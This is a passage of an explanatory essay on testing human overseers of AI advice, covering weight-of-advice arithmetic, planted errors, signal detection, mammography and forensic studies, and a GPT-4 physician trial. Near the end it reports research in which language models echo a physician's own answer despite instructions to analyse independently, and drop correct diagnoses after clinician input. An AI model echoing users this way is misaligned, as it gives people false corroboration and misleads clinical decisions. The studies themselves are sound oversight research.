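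This may be partly because physicians used poor recommendations as a starting point. The share choosing a plan next to the recommendation on the grid rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when the recommendation was poor, but fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when it was good. After a poor recommendation, physicians who chose a neighbouring plan did much better than those who chose one further away. In one case, the share making a vasopressor conditional on the patient's response to fluid rose 24 percentage points with advice. The AI could not have recommended that plan, because its list had no conditional plans. Sivaraman and colleagues call this advice adaptation. They think disagreeing with a recommendation prompted physicians to reassess the patient, and a few participants described doing so.

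The evidence for adaptation is weaker than the evidence that physicians moved towards the AI's plans. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, and the rise from 25.5% to 38.8% was not statistically significant on its own. But the analysis exposes a weakness in how many hospitals would audit such a system. If the software logs only whether a physician accepted or rejected its recommendation, a decision to keep the recommended fluids and change the vasopressors counts as a rejection, even when the physician would have chosen something quite different without the advice.

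### How far an overseer should move

People should normally revise an estimate when a better-informed colleague disagrees with it, because the disagreement gives them new information. A weight of advice above zero is therefore not a sign of a fault, but the same-answer reading of counterfactual independence effectively requires a weight of zero in every case.

The most accurate weight depends on how large the overseer's and the adviser's errors usually are, and on how far they share them. Let $\sigma_o$ be the standard deviation of the overseer's errors, which is roughly their typical size, and $\sigma_a$ that of the adviser's. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together exactly. If neither tends to guess too high or too low overall, the best constant weight is:

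$$w = \frac{\sigma_o^2 - \rho\,\sigma_o\sigma_a}{\sigma_o^2 + \sigma_a^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_o\sigma_a}$$

Suppose a pathologist's unaided estimates are typically off by 15 percentage points and the AI's by 10, and their errors are unrelated. The best weight to give the AI's estimate is 225 ÷ (225 + 100), or about 0.69. If the pathologist says 30% and the AI says 50%, the best combined estimate is about 44%. The table gives the result for this and other combinations.

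| Overseer's typical error | AI's typical error | Correlation | Best weight | Typical error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 points | 0 | 0.50 | 7.1 points |
| 10 points | 10 points | 0.5 | 0.50 | 8.7 points |
| 15 points | 10 points | 0 | 0.69 | 8.3 points |
| 15 points | 10 points | 0.5 | 0.86 | 9.8 points |
| 10 points | 20 points | 0 | 0.20 | 8.9 points |
| 10 points | 20 points | 0.5 | 0 | 10.0 points |

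A weight of 0.5, which Rosbach and colleagues cite as generally rational for independent advice, is best only when the overseer and the adviser are equally accurate. If their accuracy differs, an overseer may be right to move 86% of the way toward the advice, or not to move at all.

Shared errors reduce the value of having two estimates. The AI and the pathologist are likely to share errors if the AI learned from images labelled by similar specialists, or if the same blurred patch of tissue misleads both. When the two are equally accurate, shared errors leave the best weight unchanged. When one is more accurate, shared errors shift the best weight towards that one. In the fourth row of the table, even perfectly combining the pathologist's judgement with the AI's improves on the AI's estimate by only 0.2 points, so a hospital that pays the pathologist to make the estimates more accurate gets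 little benefit.

People usually move too little when other people advise them. Rosbach and colleagues cite research that puts the average weight on advice at about 0.3, below the benchmark for an equally good adviser. The experts in their own study moved about halfway toward the AI's estimate. Excluding ties and some other cases, the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's first one in 297 of 531 cases, or 56%. If that is a fair guide to their relative accuracy, the experts moved a reasonable amount.

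### Moving equally far for good and bad advice

The average weight an overseer gives to advice can be reasonable even if the overseer never notices bad advice. Suppose two samples each contain 40% tumour cells, and a pathologist first estimates 30% for each. The AI estimates 42% for one and 10% for the other.

| Pathologist | Final estimate after advice of 42% | Final estimate after advice of 10% | Average error |
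|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 30% | 30% | 10 points |
| Moves halfway both times | 36% | 20% | 12 points |
| Moves 80% towards the good advice and 20% towards the bad | 39.6% | 26% | 7.2 points |

The last two pathologists both have an average weight of 0.5, but one does worse than they would have alone, while the other does considerably better. To tell them apart, an auditor has to calculate the weight separately for good and bad advice. If the two weights are equal, the overseer is probably either not checking the advice or checking it without finding the errors.

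Equal weights can still produce accurate estimates. If the AI is usually right and the overseer cannot recognise its mistakes, the overseer should give its advice the same weight each time, set at whatever constant value works best. This is a sensible way to use the AI, but it doesn't catch the AI's errors.

Rosbach and colleagues split their results by whether the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate. The regression weight on the AI's estimate was 0.74 when it was closer and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts seem substantially able to distinguish good advice from bad, although 0.30 is still a lot of weight to put on advice worse than their own judgement.

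The gap between 0.74 and 0.30 is probably too large, however. An expert's first estimate is most likely to be worse than the AI's when the expert has made an unusually big error. The expert would then tend to do better on a second look even without advice, which would bring them closer to the AI's good estimate. When the first estimate is unusually accurate, the AI's is more likely to be the worse of the two, and the expert has less reason to move. Sorting the advice by its own error, regardless of the expert's first estimate, would remove much of this problem, as would a comparison with a group that judged the images twice without the AI.

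Controlling the advice would be better still. For the same image, researchers can show some overseers a correct AI reading and others a wrong one, as they have done with mammograms. The image is then equally difficult for both groups, so any difference in how far they move must come from the advice or from chance.

An auditor should be cautious about applying any of these measures to one person. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* reports that the usual tests do not consistently measure how easily an individual is swayed, even though anchoring is easy to demonstrate in groups. Advice differs from an arbitrary anchor, but a weight based on 20 images would also be a poor reason to take a pathologist off the rota. A hospital can first pool the results for a whole department, then use a fresh set of cases to retest anyone whose weights look unusual.

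## Testing whether overseers reject wrong advice

The simplest way to find out whether radiologists reject the software's mistakes is to wait for it to make some. If it is wrong on 1% of scans, collecting 60 mistakes takes about 6,000 scans, and someone has to identify them. The hospital's records won't help much, because a mistake is usually discovered when a radiologist catches it, and the mistakes that radiologists approved look like any other agreement. A rejection rate based on known mistakes is therefore likely to be too high, and the only way to correct it is to have specialists reread the scans.

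The alternative is to plant errors by putting deliberately wrong advice among real cases. Suppose radiologists reject 45 of 60 planted errors. The estimated rejection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 84%. If they reject 15 of 20, the estimate is the same but the interval widens to roughly 53% to 89%. A hospital that wants to be confident that the true rate is above 70% would need 49 rejections out of 60.

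These intervals treat every planted error as separate evidence. Showing the same 12 errors to five radiologists also produces 60 judgements, but if two of the 12 are very easy to spot, all five radiologists will probably reject them, so the interval understates the real uncertainty.

### How to plant an error

A hospital could run the test like this:

1. Collect old scans for which later follow-up or a panel of specialists has settled the right answer. Reversing the software's advice on today's scans is risky, because the software may have been wrong and the "error" would then be correct.
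2. Choose errors like those the software makes, in similar proportions and with the usual heat map and confidence score. The best ones are scans that the software really did get wrong.
3. Mix them into the normal queue, along with old scans on which the advice is correct. Otherwise radiologists may learn that an old scan means a planted error.
4. Hold each planted case's report as soon as the radiologist signs it, so that it cannot reach a patient's record or prompt a phone call to the ward. Then tell the radiologist what it was.
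5. Count how often radiologists reject the correct advice as well as the wrong advice.
6. Show the same scans without advice to other radiologists. A radiologist who approves a planted error may have trusted the software too much, or may have been unable to read that scan anyway.

Rejections in everyday work are a poor substitute for the fifth step. If radiologists reject 2% of the software's advice and 1% of the advice is wrong, anywhere from none to half of their rejections could be right.

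### Separating skill from suspicion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, can stop an overseer from passing the test by rejecting everything. It assumes that the overseer feels some degree of suspicion about each piece of advice, feels more on average when the advice is wrong, and rejects any advice whose suspicion exceeds a personal threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average suspicion for right advice and for wrong advice, and bias is where the threshold lies.

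With $r_w$ as the rejection rate for wrong advice and $r_c$ as the rate for correct advice, the usual formulas are:

$$\text{sensitivity} = z(r_w) - z(r_c) \qquad \text{bias} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(r_w) + z(r_c)\,]$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A sensitivity of 0 means that the overseer cannot tell wrong advice from right. A positive bias means reluctance to reject. (Doctors use "sensitivity" differently, for the share of ill patients that a test detects.)

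The table compares four invented overseers on yes-or-no cases where the AI is right 95% of the time.

| Overseer | Rejects wrong advice | Rejects correct advice | Sensitivity | Bias | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning, quick to reject | 75% | 5% | 2.3 | 0.5 | 94% |
| Discerning, slow to reject | 40% | 0.5% | 2.3 | 1.4 | 96.5% |
| Less discerning | 75% | 40% | 0.9 | −0.2 | 61% |
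| Indiscriminate | 75% | 75% | 0 | −0.7 | 28% |

Three of the overseers catch the same share of the planted errors, though one of those three cannot recognise errors at all. The first two overseers are equally good at recognising errors but differ in how suspicious they must be before they act. The one who needs more suspicion makes more accurate decisions overall, but a hospital that is especially worried about missed clots might still prefer the other.

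The distinction also helps in choosing a remedy. More training or more time per scan may improve sensitivity, whereas telling radiologists to be more sceptical will mostly shift the threshold. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to overseers of AI, covering both inaccurate and unfair outputs.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard code for breast imaging findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

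| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. They had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study.

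The fall in accuracy from about 80% to 20% overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it compares them with right suggestions rather than with no suggestion. The right suggestions presumably account for some of the 80%. A wrong answer also doesn't show that a radiologist accepted the advice, since BI-RADS has several categories and the radiologist could reject the suggested one and choose another that was also wrong.

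In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by using a commercial AI's real mistakes and comparing readings made with and without the AI. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and again with the AI six weeks later. The researchers chose the mammograms to include 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy cases in which it had marked something as suspicious.

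Working alone, the readers found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI missed, compared with 39% when they worked with the AI. All the readers worked alone first, so any benefit from practice should have raised the second figure.

The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared 21% of the healthy cases it had flagged when working alone and 39% with the AI. The AI marked any region scoring at least 10 out of 100, and readers may have done better because they found low scores reassuring. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy case with marks scored at 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious when working alone, but only two did with the AI.

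A hospital that planted only false alarms would have concluded that the AI made these readers better at rejecting errors. Hospitals also need to plant cases in which the AI misses a cancer, and to calculate a separate rejection rate for them.

In another experiment, a team led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane secretly shifted 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but plausible. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when they saw it before making their own decision. They followed it in 32 of 180 (18%) when heat maps showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI. Their accuracy on the unaltered cases was 90.1% with the heat maps and 86.2% unaided, so they had not simply come to distrust all the AI's advice. But they always did the readings with heat maps last,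 when they were seeing each mammogram for the third time, which may account for part of the improvement.

Experience often helps, as it did in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63% of scans with false AI findings as unremarkable when working alone, but only 23% when using the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with and without it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiology residents with deliberately wrong risk estimates from a chatbot. The residents chose the right next step for the patient 84% of the time with correct estimates and 67% with wrong ones. Early-stage residents' diagnoses got worse, while advanced residents' diagnoses were stable.

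People do not always defer more to a machine than to a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from an AI rather than a person.

### When the overseer knows the advice is unfair

Some bad advice looks reasonable in every case. A hiring system that favours men will sometimes recommend a man who is the better candidate, and the unfairness shows only across many decisions.

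The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct for this. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay.

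One group of professionals had no AI. Another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The third had a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) compared how professionals chose between applicants with a fair AI, a generic AI, or no AI. The professionals gave the two AIs' grades about equal weight, and a warning did not make them less likely to follow the advice. They tended to favour women without an AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the generic AI. Yet they followed neither AI closely, choosing an applicant only about 55% of the time even when an AI graded that applicant two points above the other. The study concludes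 that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

The professionals' pay makes the results harder to interpret. They earned more if the people they chose did well, and most would have earned more by always following either AI than they did by choosing for themselves. Someone who accepted the generic AI's advice may have noticed the discrimination and accepted the advice anyway because it paid more. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Getting better at detecting discrimination would not help an overseer who knowingly accepts it, because that overseer lacks what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions.

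The experiment also had no correct answer for each pair, so it could not score a rejection as right or wrong. A company could get closer to a correct answer by planting pairs of applications that differ only in gender and counting how often the overseer's decision changes. Or it could lower the score of someone known to be suitable. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses the example of a system that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100, where the main risk is a score below the applicant's actual suitability. Someone still has to decide what counts as unfair. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that fairness has several definitions and that no system can satisfy all of them at once.

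### Fake weapons in airport baggage

Airports have planted test cases in routine baggage screening for years. While a security officer checks X-ray images of passengers' bags, software inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into some of the images. The officer then learns whether they caught it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that, under EU rules, officers at many airports who catch too few of these planted items must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

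These officers are looking for weapons rather than checking an AI's advice. The nearest equivalent in the hospital is a scan that shows a clot but that the software has marked as clear.

At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, officers caught 88% of the fakes, but some of the fakes were too easy. The researchers asked 51 officers to rate 600 images and estimated from the ratings that 34% of the airport's fakes were unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and others were where no terrorist would hide them, such as on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the fakes that the software had projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those inside a bag.

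Riz à Porta and colleagues therefore think that the 88% probably overstates how many real weapons the officers would catch. They still consider the fakes useful for comparing officers, because officers who catch more fakes also do better on a separate certification test. A hospital could likewise use planted errors to compare two displays, even if it doubted that the rejection rate applied to real errors.

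The researchers advise against putting every fake inside a bag. This would make the fakes more realistic, but officers might then stop looking carefully at trays of loose items. A hospital that planted errors only in lung scans could have the same problem with scans of other parts of the body.

### Errors that are too rare to expect

Airports also plant fake weapons because people tend to miss things they seldom see. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed it 7% of the time when it was in half the images and 30% of the time when it was in 1% of them. These figures are reported in a later paper, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport officers are also susceptible. In North American breast screening, there are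 three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

In signal detection terms, much of the low-prevalence effect seems to be a change in bias. People who rarely see a target need more evidence before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) analyse the experiments as shifts in bias in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

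If the same thing happens with wrong advice, which seems likely, overseers will miss a larger share of an AI's errors as the AI improves. The high error rate in the mammography experiments may also have made oversight look more effective than it would be in routine use. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong in both Dratsch and colleagues' main set and Pesapane's experiment, far more than radiologists would normally expect from such software.

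Frequent planted errors shorten a test but make it less realistic. If the software is wrong 1% of the time and the hospital makes one case in 20 a planted error, it gets its 60 errors in 1,200 cases instead of 6,000. But radiologists now see wrong advice about 6% of the time, and may reject more of it than they normally would. Planting errors in only 1% of cases is more realistic, but takes as long as waiting for natural ones. It still saves the hospital from rereading every case to find the errors.

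A hospital could instead plant errors permanently, as airports do, so that the higher error rate becomes part of normal work. The evidence that this improves detection is mixed. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways of reducing the effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one, adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback, helped people find more rare targets, and it also produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each case.

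Planting errors in the AI's advice all year makes it harder for radiologists to behave differently during a test. If they hear that the hospital will test them in March, they will probably check more carefully that month. The hospital can tell them that it plants errors all year without revealing which cases contain them. If it can only run a short test, it should compare how often radiologists reject correct advice before and during the test. A rise would suggest that they have become more suspicious of all advice, and that they will reject fewer errors when the test ends.

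### Errors nobody thought to plant

Suppose half the software's errors are false flags, 30% are small missed clots, and 20% come from a new scanner that nobody knows is causing trouble. Radiologists catch 90% of the false flags, 60% of the missed clots and 10% of the scanner errors. A test that plants only the first two kinds, in the right proportions, will give a rejection rate of 79%, but the true rate is 65%. Planting more errors of the same two kinds would make the hospital more confident in the wrong figure.

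Choosing errors from the software's past record doesn't solve this, because an update can introduce new errors and the record may omit ones that everyone approved. The hospital can look for these missing errors by having specialists reread a random sample of ordinary scans without seeing the software's advice or the original report. At an error rate of 1%, rereading 500 scans would reveal about five errors. That is too few to estimate a rejection rate, but even one error of an unfamiliar kind would show what the next set of planted cases should include.

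## Second opinions, and who should judge first

A blind second opinion is a judgement made without knowledge of the first, as when a specialist rereads a scan without seeing the software's advice or the original report. Hospitals and crime laboratories arranged second opinions long before AI, and their experience helps in deciding what information a radiologist and an AI should each be given about the other's answer.

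### Three arrangements

When the AI goes first, the radiologist opens the scan with the flag already on the screen. When the radiologist goes first, they record a conclusion, then see the AI's, and may change their mind. In the third arrangement, neither has access to the other's answer, and a colleague or a fixed rule compares the two afterwards.

| Arrangement | Overseer's unaided judgement | AI's independence from the overseer | Who settles a disagreement |
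|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | Lost | Preserved | The overseer |
| Human first | Preserved, if the overseer records it | Preserved only if nobody gives the AI the overseer's answer | The overseer |
| Both blind | Preserved | Preserved | A rule or a third judge |

Keeping the AI's opinion independent of the doctor's is seldom a problem with software that reads only the image, but it becomes one with chatbots, because doctors can type in their own opinion along with the facts of the case.

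Losing the unaided judgement can harm patients. In the British mammography experiment by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, when readers could see the AI's output, they found far fewer of the cancers it had missed. But recording a judgement first doesn't help the patient if the reader writes "suspicious" and then deletes it after seeing the AI's "clear". The benefit of judging first depends on what the hospital does when the two answers differ.

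### Two readers for one mammogram

European guidelines recommend that two people examine every screening mammogram, and programmes differ on whether the second can see what the first decided. *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues, 2015) compared the two practices in the south of the Netherlands. The programme alternated between them every month for two years, covering 87,487 mammograms. Whenever the two readers disagreed, the woman went for further tests.

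| | Second reader blind | Second reader saw the first decision |
|---|---|---|
| Women referred for tests | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| False alarms | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 83% | 76% |

Klompenhouwer and colleagues estimate that, for every 1,000 women, blind reading finds 0.9 more cancers at screening and leaves 0.6 fewer to appear before the next screening. It also leads to 4.4 more women being recalled, about five for each extra cancer found. The difference in cancers found per 1,000 mammograms could be due to chance, but the difference in the share of cancers found at screening probably is not. The researchers recommended blind reading despite the extra recalls.

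English breast screening centres send disagreements to a third reader or a group. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied the records of 1.1 million women at 43 centres. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader had cleared her, seeing the decision made no difference. Blind second reading was associated with slightly fewer recalls after arbitration (3.96% against 4.16%) and no clear change in the number of cancers found. Differences between centres probably explain some of this, because first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blind, even though first readers had no earlier decision to see.

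Blind reading therefore meant more recalls in the Netherlands and fewer in England, and the rules for disagreements explain much of the contrast. Under the Dutch rule, one reader's recall is enough, so a second reader can only add recalls. Under the English rule, a doubtful recall usually goes ahead without a third opinion if the second reader agrees with it, but if the second reader disagrees, someone can cancel it. The studies still don't fully agree, because the Dutch figures suggest that knowing a colleague had cleared a woman discouraged second readers from recalling her, while Cooper and colleagues found no sign of this in England.

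Even a fully independent second reader adds less than the first. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 mammograms that two Dutch readers had each judged blind. The first reading led to 2,928 recalls and found 616 cancers. The second reader recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer. Each extra cancer took roughly 1,200 extra readings and between seven and eight recalls, compared with about five recalls per cancer for the first reader.

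### Nurses who check each other's doses

Many children's hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before the first one gives it. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook and colleagues had observers follow 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital while they gave 5,140 doses. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of those doses.

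Only 36 of the required checks, or 1%, were independent. Another 92.5% were what the researchers call primed checks, in which the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. The rest were incomplete or didn't happen. An auditor who counted completed checks would have found over 90% compliance.

The required checks made no detectable difference to the number of errors, although they took 6.4 minutes each on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Only 36 checks were independent, too few to tell whether independent checking would have worked better. When nurses chose to double-check a dose that the rules did not cover, the odds of an error were 29% lower. They may have saved these checks for doses that worried them and done them properly, or the nurses who volunteered may have been more careful in general.

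*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, helps explain why primed checks are so common. Two nurses had to sign, but the wards lacked the people and time for two full checks. Some nurses also thought the second check was unnecessary for many medicines, because they knew the medicines and the patients. One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts.

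The wider evidence is thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found only 13 studies, of very uneven quality. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that hospitals should keep using independent checks, but judiciously. According to *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a more recent review, the second nurse should work from the original order and compare it with the prepared dose before learning what the first nurse concluded. By that standard, a radiologist who opens a scan with the AI's flag on it and clicks "agree" is doing a primed check.

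### Fingerprints after the Mayfield error

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. The FBI matched a fingerprint on a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Three of its examiners and a court-appointed expert agreed on the match. Spanish police then identified the print as belonging to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The FBI released Mayfield after holding him for two weeks.

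Mayfield's name had come from an FBI computer system that searched millions of stored fingerprints and listed the 10 or 20 most similar. The larger the database, the more likely such a search is to turn up a stranger whose print happens to look very much like the right one. The examiners were therefore checking an unusually misleading suggestion from a machine.

In a 2006 report, the US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General concluded that the FBI examiners had used circular reasoning. They used clear details in Mayfield's own prints to interpret unclear parts of the print from the bag, and so saw features that were not there. When the Spanish police reported that the prints did not match, the examiners said they were absolutely confident before finding out why the Spanish disagreed.

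At the time, FBI examiners could choose who would verify their work. The laboratory verified only declared matches, so the verifier always knew what the first examiner had concluded. These practices may have caused the error, but the investigators found too little evidence to say so, partly because the outside expert had made the same mistake. Up to ten details of the two prints corresponded, which is extraordinarily rare and might have misled a blind verifier as well. Keeping two people apart stops one from influencing the other, but the same difficult evidence can still mislead both.

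DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) describes what the laboratory changed:

- Examiners finish and document their analysis of the crime-scene print before they look at anyone's known prints. If they notice something new during the comparison, they mark it on a separate photograph.
- When a conclusion rests on a single print, an examiner from another team verifies it blind, using an unmarked photograph.
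- Blind verifiers also get some prints that the first examiner had excluded or found inconclusive, so they can't assume that every case is a match.
- Every disagreement goes into the case file, even if the two examiners settle it by talking.

The FBI also tried to create decoy cases for its verifiers, but gave up because they took too long to make. The examiners the investigators interviewed said they could not guess the first conclusion from the blind packages. The laboratory blind-verified 174 older identifications that, like Mayfield's, rested on a single print from a computer search. It found no errors.

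Forensic scientists call this kind of procedure sequential unmasking, because examiners get potentially biasing information only after they have recorded what they see without it. The original version let them revise their first analysis freely as long as they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, objected that documentation makes a biased change easier to see but does not prevent it. They proposed that examiners also record at the start how confident they are in their first analysis. A laboratory could then allow changes to tentative judgements but ask another examiner to do a blind review of any change to a confident one. It could also limit the number of changes, or let examiners add details but not delete them. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) summarises a worksheet that helps laboratories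 use an expanded version of sequential unmasking in their casework.

### Early experiments with AI

Researchers began testing similar ideas with AI before chatbots were widely used. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. Some participants saw the suggestions immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to request the suggestions, or wait 30 seconds for them.

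These three ways of delaying the advice led people to follow wrong suggestions less often than when they saw the advice immediately, but participants still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The designs were most helpful to people who enjoyed effortful thinking, so they may be least helpful to overseers who rarely check the advice. A hospital that introduces a step its staff dislike should expect some of them to look for shortcuts, as the nurses did.

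In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's output from the start, while the other made a provisional diagnosis first. The radiologists who went first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right, and rarely changed their provisional answers when it disagreed. They also found it less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to want a colleague's opinion, although disagreement seems a good reason to ask for one.

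Making a provisional diagnosis did not take the radiologists any longer, and the order made little difference for findings that could threaten the dog's life. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists overall, but those who saw its output first gained only slightly because they accepted its mistakes too. In signal detection terms, recording an answer first seems to have made the radiologists less willing to accept advice, good or bad, but no better at recognising which advice was wrong. According to Fogliato and colleagues, one earlier experiment with non-experts found a marginal gain in accuracy from predicting first, and another found no difference.

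### A trial with 70 physicians

A newer trial used a chatbot instead of image software. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate*, gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases based on real patients, with an hour to complete as many as they could. The researchers used a version of GPT-4 with special instructions, and assigned each small group of participants at random to one of two procedures:

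- **AI first:** 27 physicians pasted the case into the system and read its analysis before giving their own answer.
- **AI second:** 43 physicians answered first, using ordinary resources such as PubMed and Google. They then pasted in the case together with their answer, read the AI's analysis, and kept or revised what they had written.

In both groups, the system could then compare the two analyses and discuss them with the physician. Graders scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps without knowing who had given each answer.

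| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians with AI second | 82% |
| Physicians with AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives the AI's own score as 90% instead of 87%. Everett and colleagues do not explain the difference, but 87% is the mean, and 90% is apparently their reported median of 89.5%, rounded. The physicians' scores are means, so 87% is the fairer comparison.

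Both groups did better with the AI than physicians did without it, mainly because fewer scores were very low. The three-point gap between the groups could easily be chance. The researchers also analyzed the final diagnosis and next steps separately, calling these clinically actionable decisions. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on them, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 16 points.

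Physicians who got the AI's advice second improved their actionable decisions by 14.9 points compared with their own first answers. Their scores rose in 52 cases (about 36%) and fell in 12 (about 8%). Unlike the veterinary radiologists, these physicians were quite willing to reconsider. A third of them never discussed the case with the AI beyond the required input, but all of that third changed something after reading its analysis.

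The 75% comes from these physicians' first answers, not from a separate group who never had the AI. Some of their improvement may therefore come simply from looking at the case a second time.

The AI-first advantage on actionable decisions is the best argument here for showing advice early. But this AI scored higher than the unaided physicians, so anything that made physicians follow it more closely would probably have raised their scores. Everett and colleagues suspect the AI's analysis was more persuasive when physicians saw it before finishing their own. They planted no errors in the AI's advice and do not report how often physicians rejected wrong advice, so the trial does not show which order is better for catching the AI's mistakes. They describe the trial as exploratory, and its written cases spared physicians the work of getting the facts from a patient.

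Physicians who went first took slightly longer, averaging 688 seconds per case compared with 631 for those who saw the AI's advice first, but the difference could be chance. Six physicians in the AI-second group had not followed the instructions on every case. Without them, that group's average rises to 723 seconds, about a minute and a half longer than the AI-first group's.

### When the AI repeats the doctor's answer

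In the AI-second group, the system received the physician's answer together with the case, with instructions to analyse the case independently before considering that answer. To see whether it did, Everett and colleagues compared the AI's supposedly independent analyses in 29 cases from each group, all drawn from two of the written cases.

| All the physician's suggestions also appeared in the AI's analysis | AI had not seen them | AI had seen them |
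|---|---|---|
| Three initial diagnoses | 3% | 48% |
| Next steps | 24% | 52% |

A physician who reads such an analysis seems to have support from a second source, but part of that support is their own answer repeated. Chad's agreement with Beth in Barnett's logic exam was worth little for the same reason. The copying may also help explain why the AI-first group did better, since physicians in the other group got less new information.

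In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions and settings of eight models on 61 published medical cases. Each model analysed a case alone and again after seeing a clinician's suggestions. When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it less often than when they worked alone, by an average of 5.4 percentage points. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed. An expert's list raised the average by 20.4 points, but it contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could improve just by repeating it.

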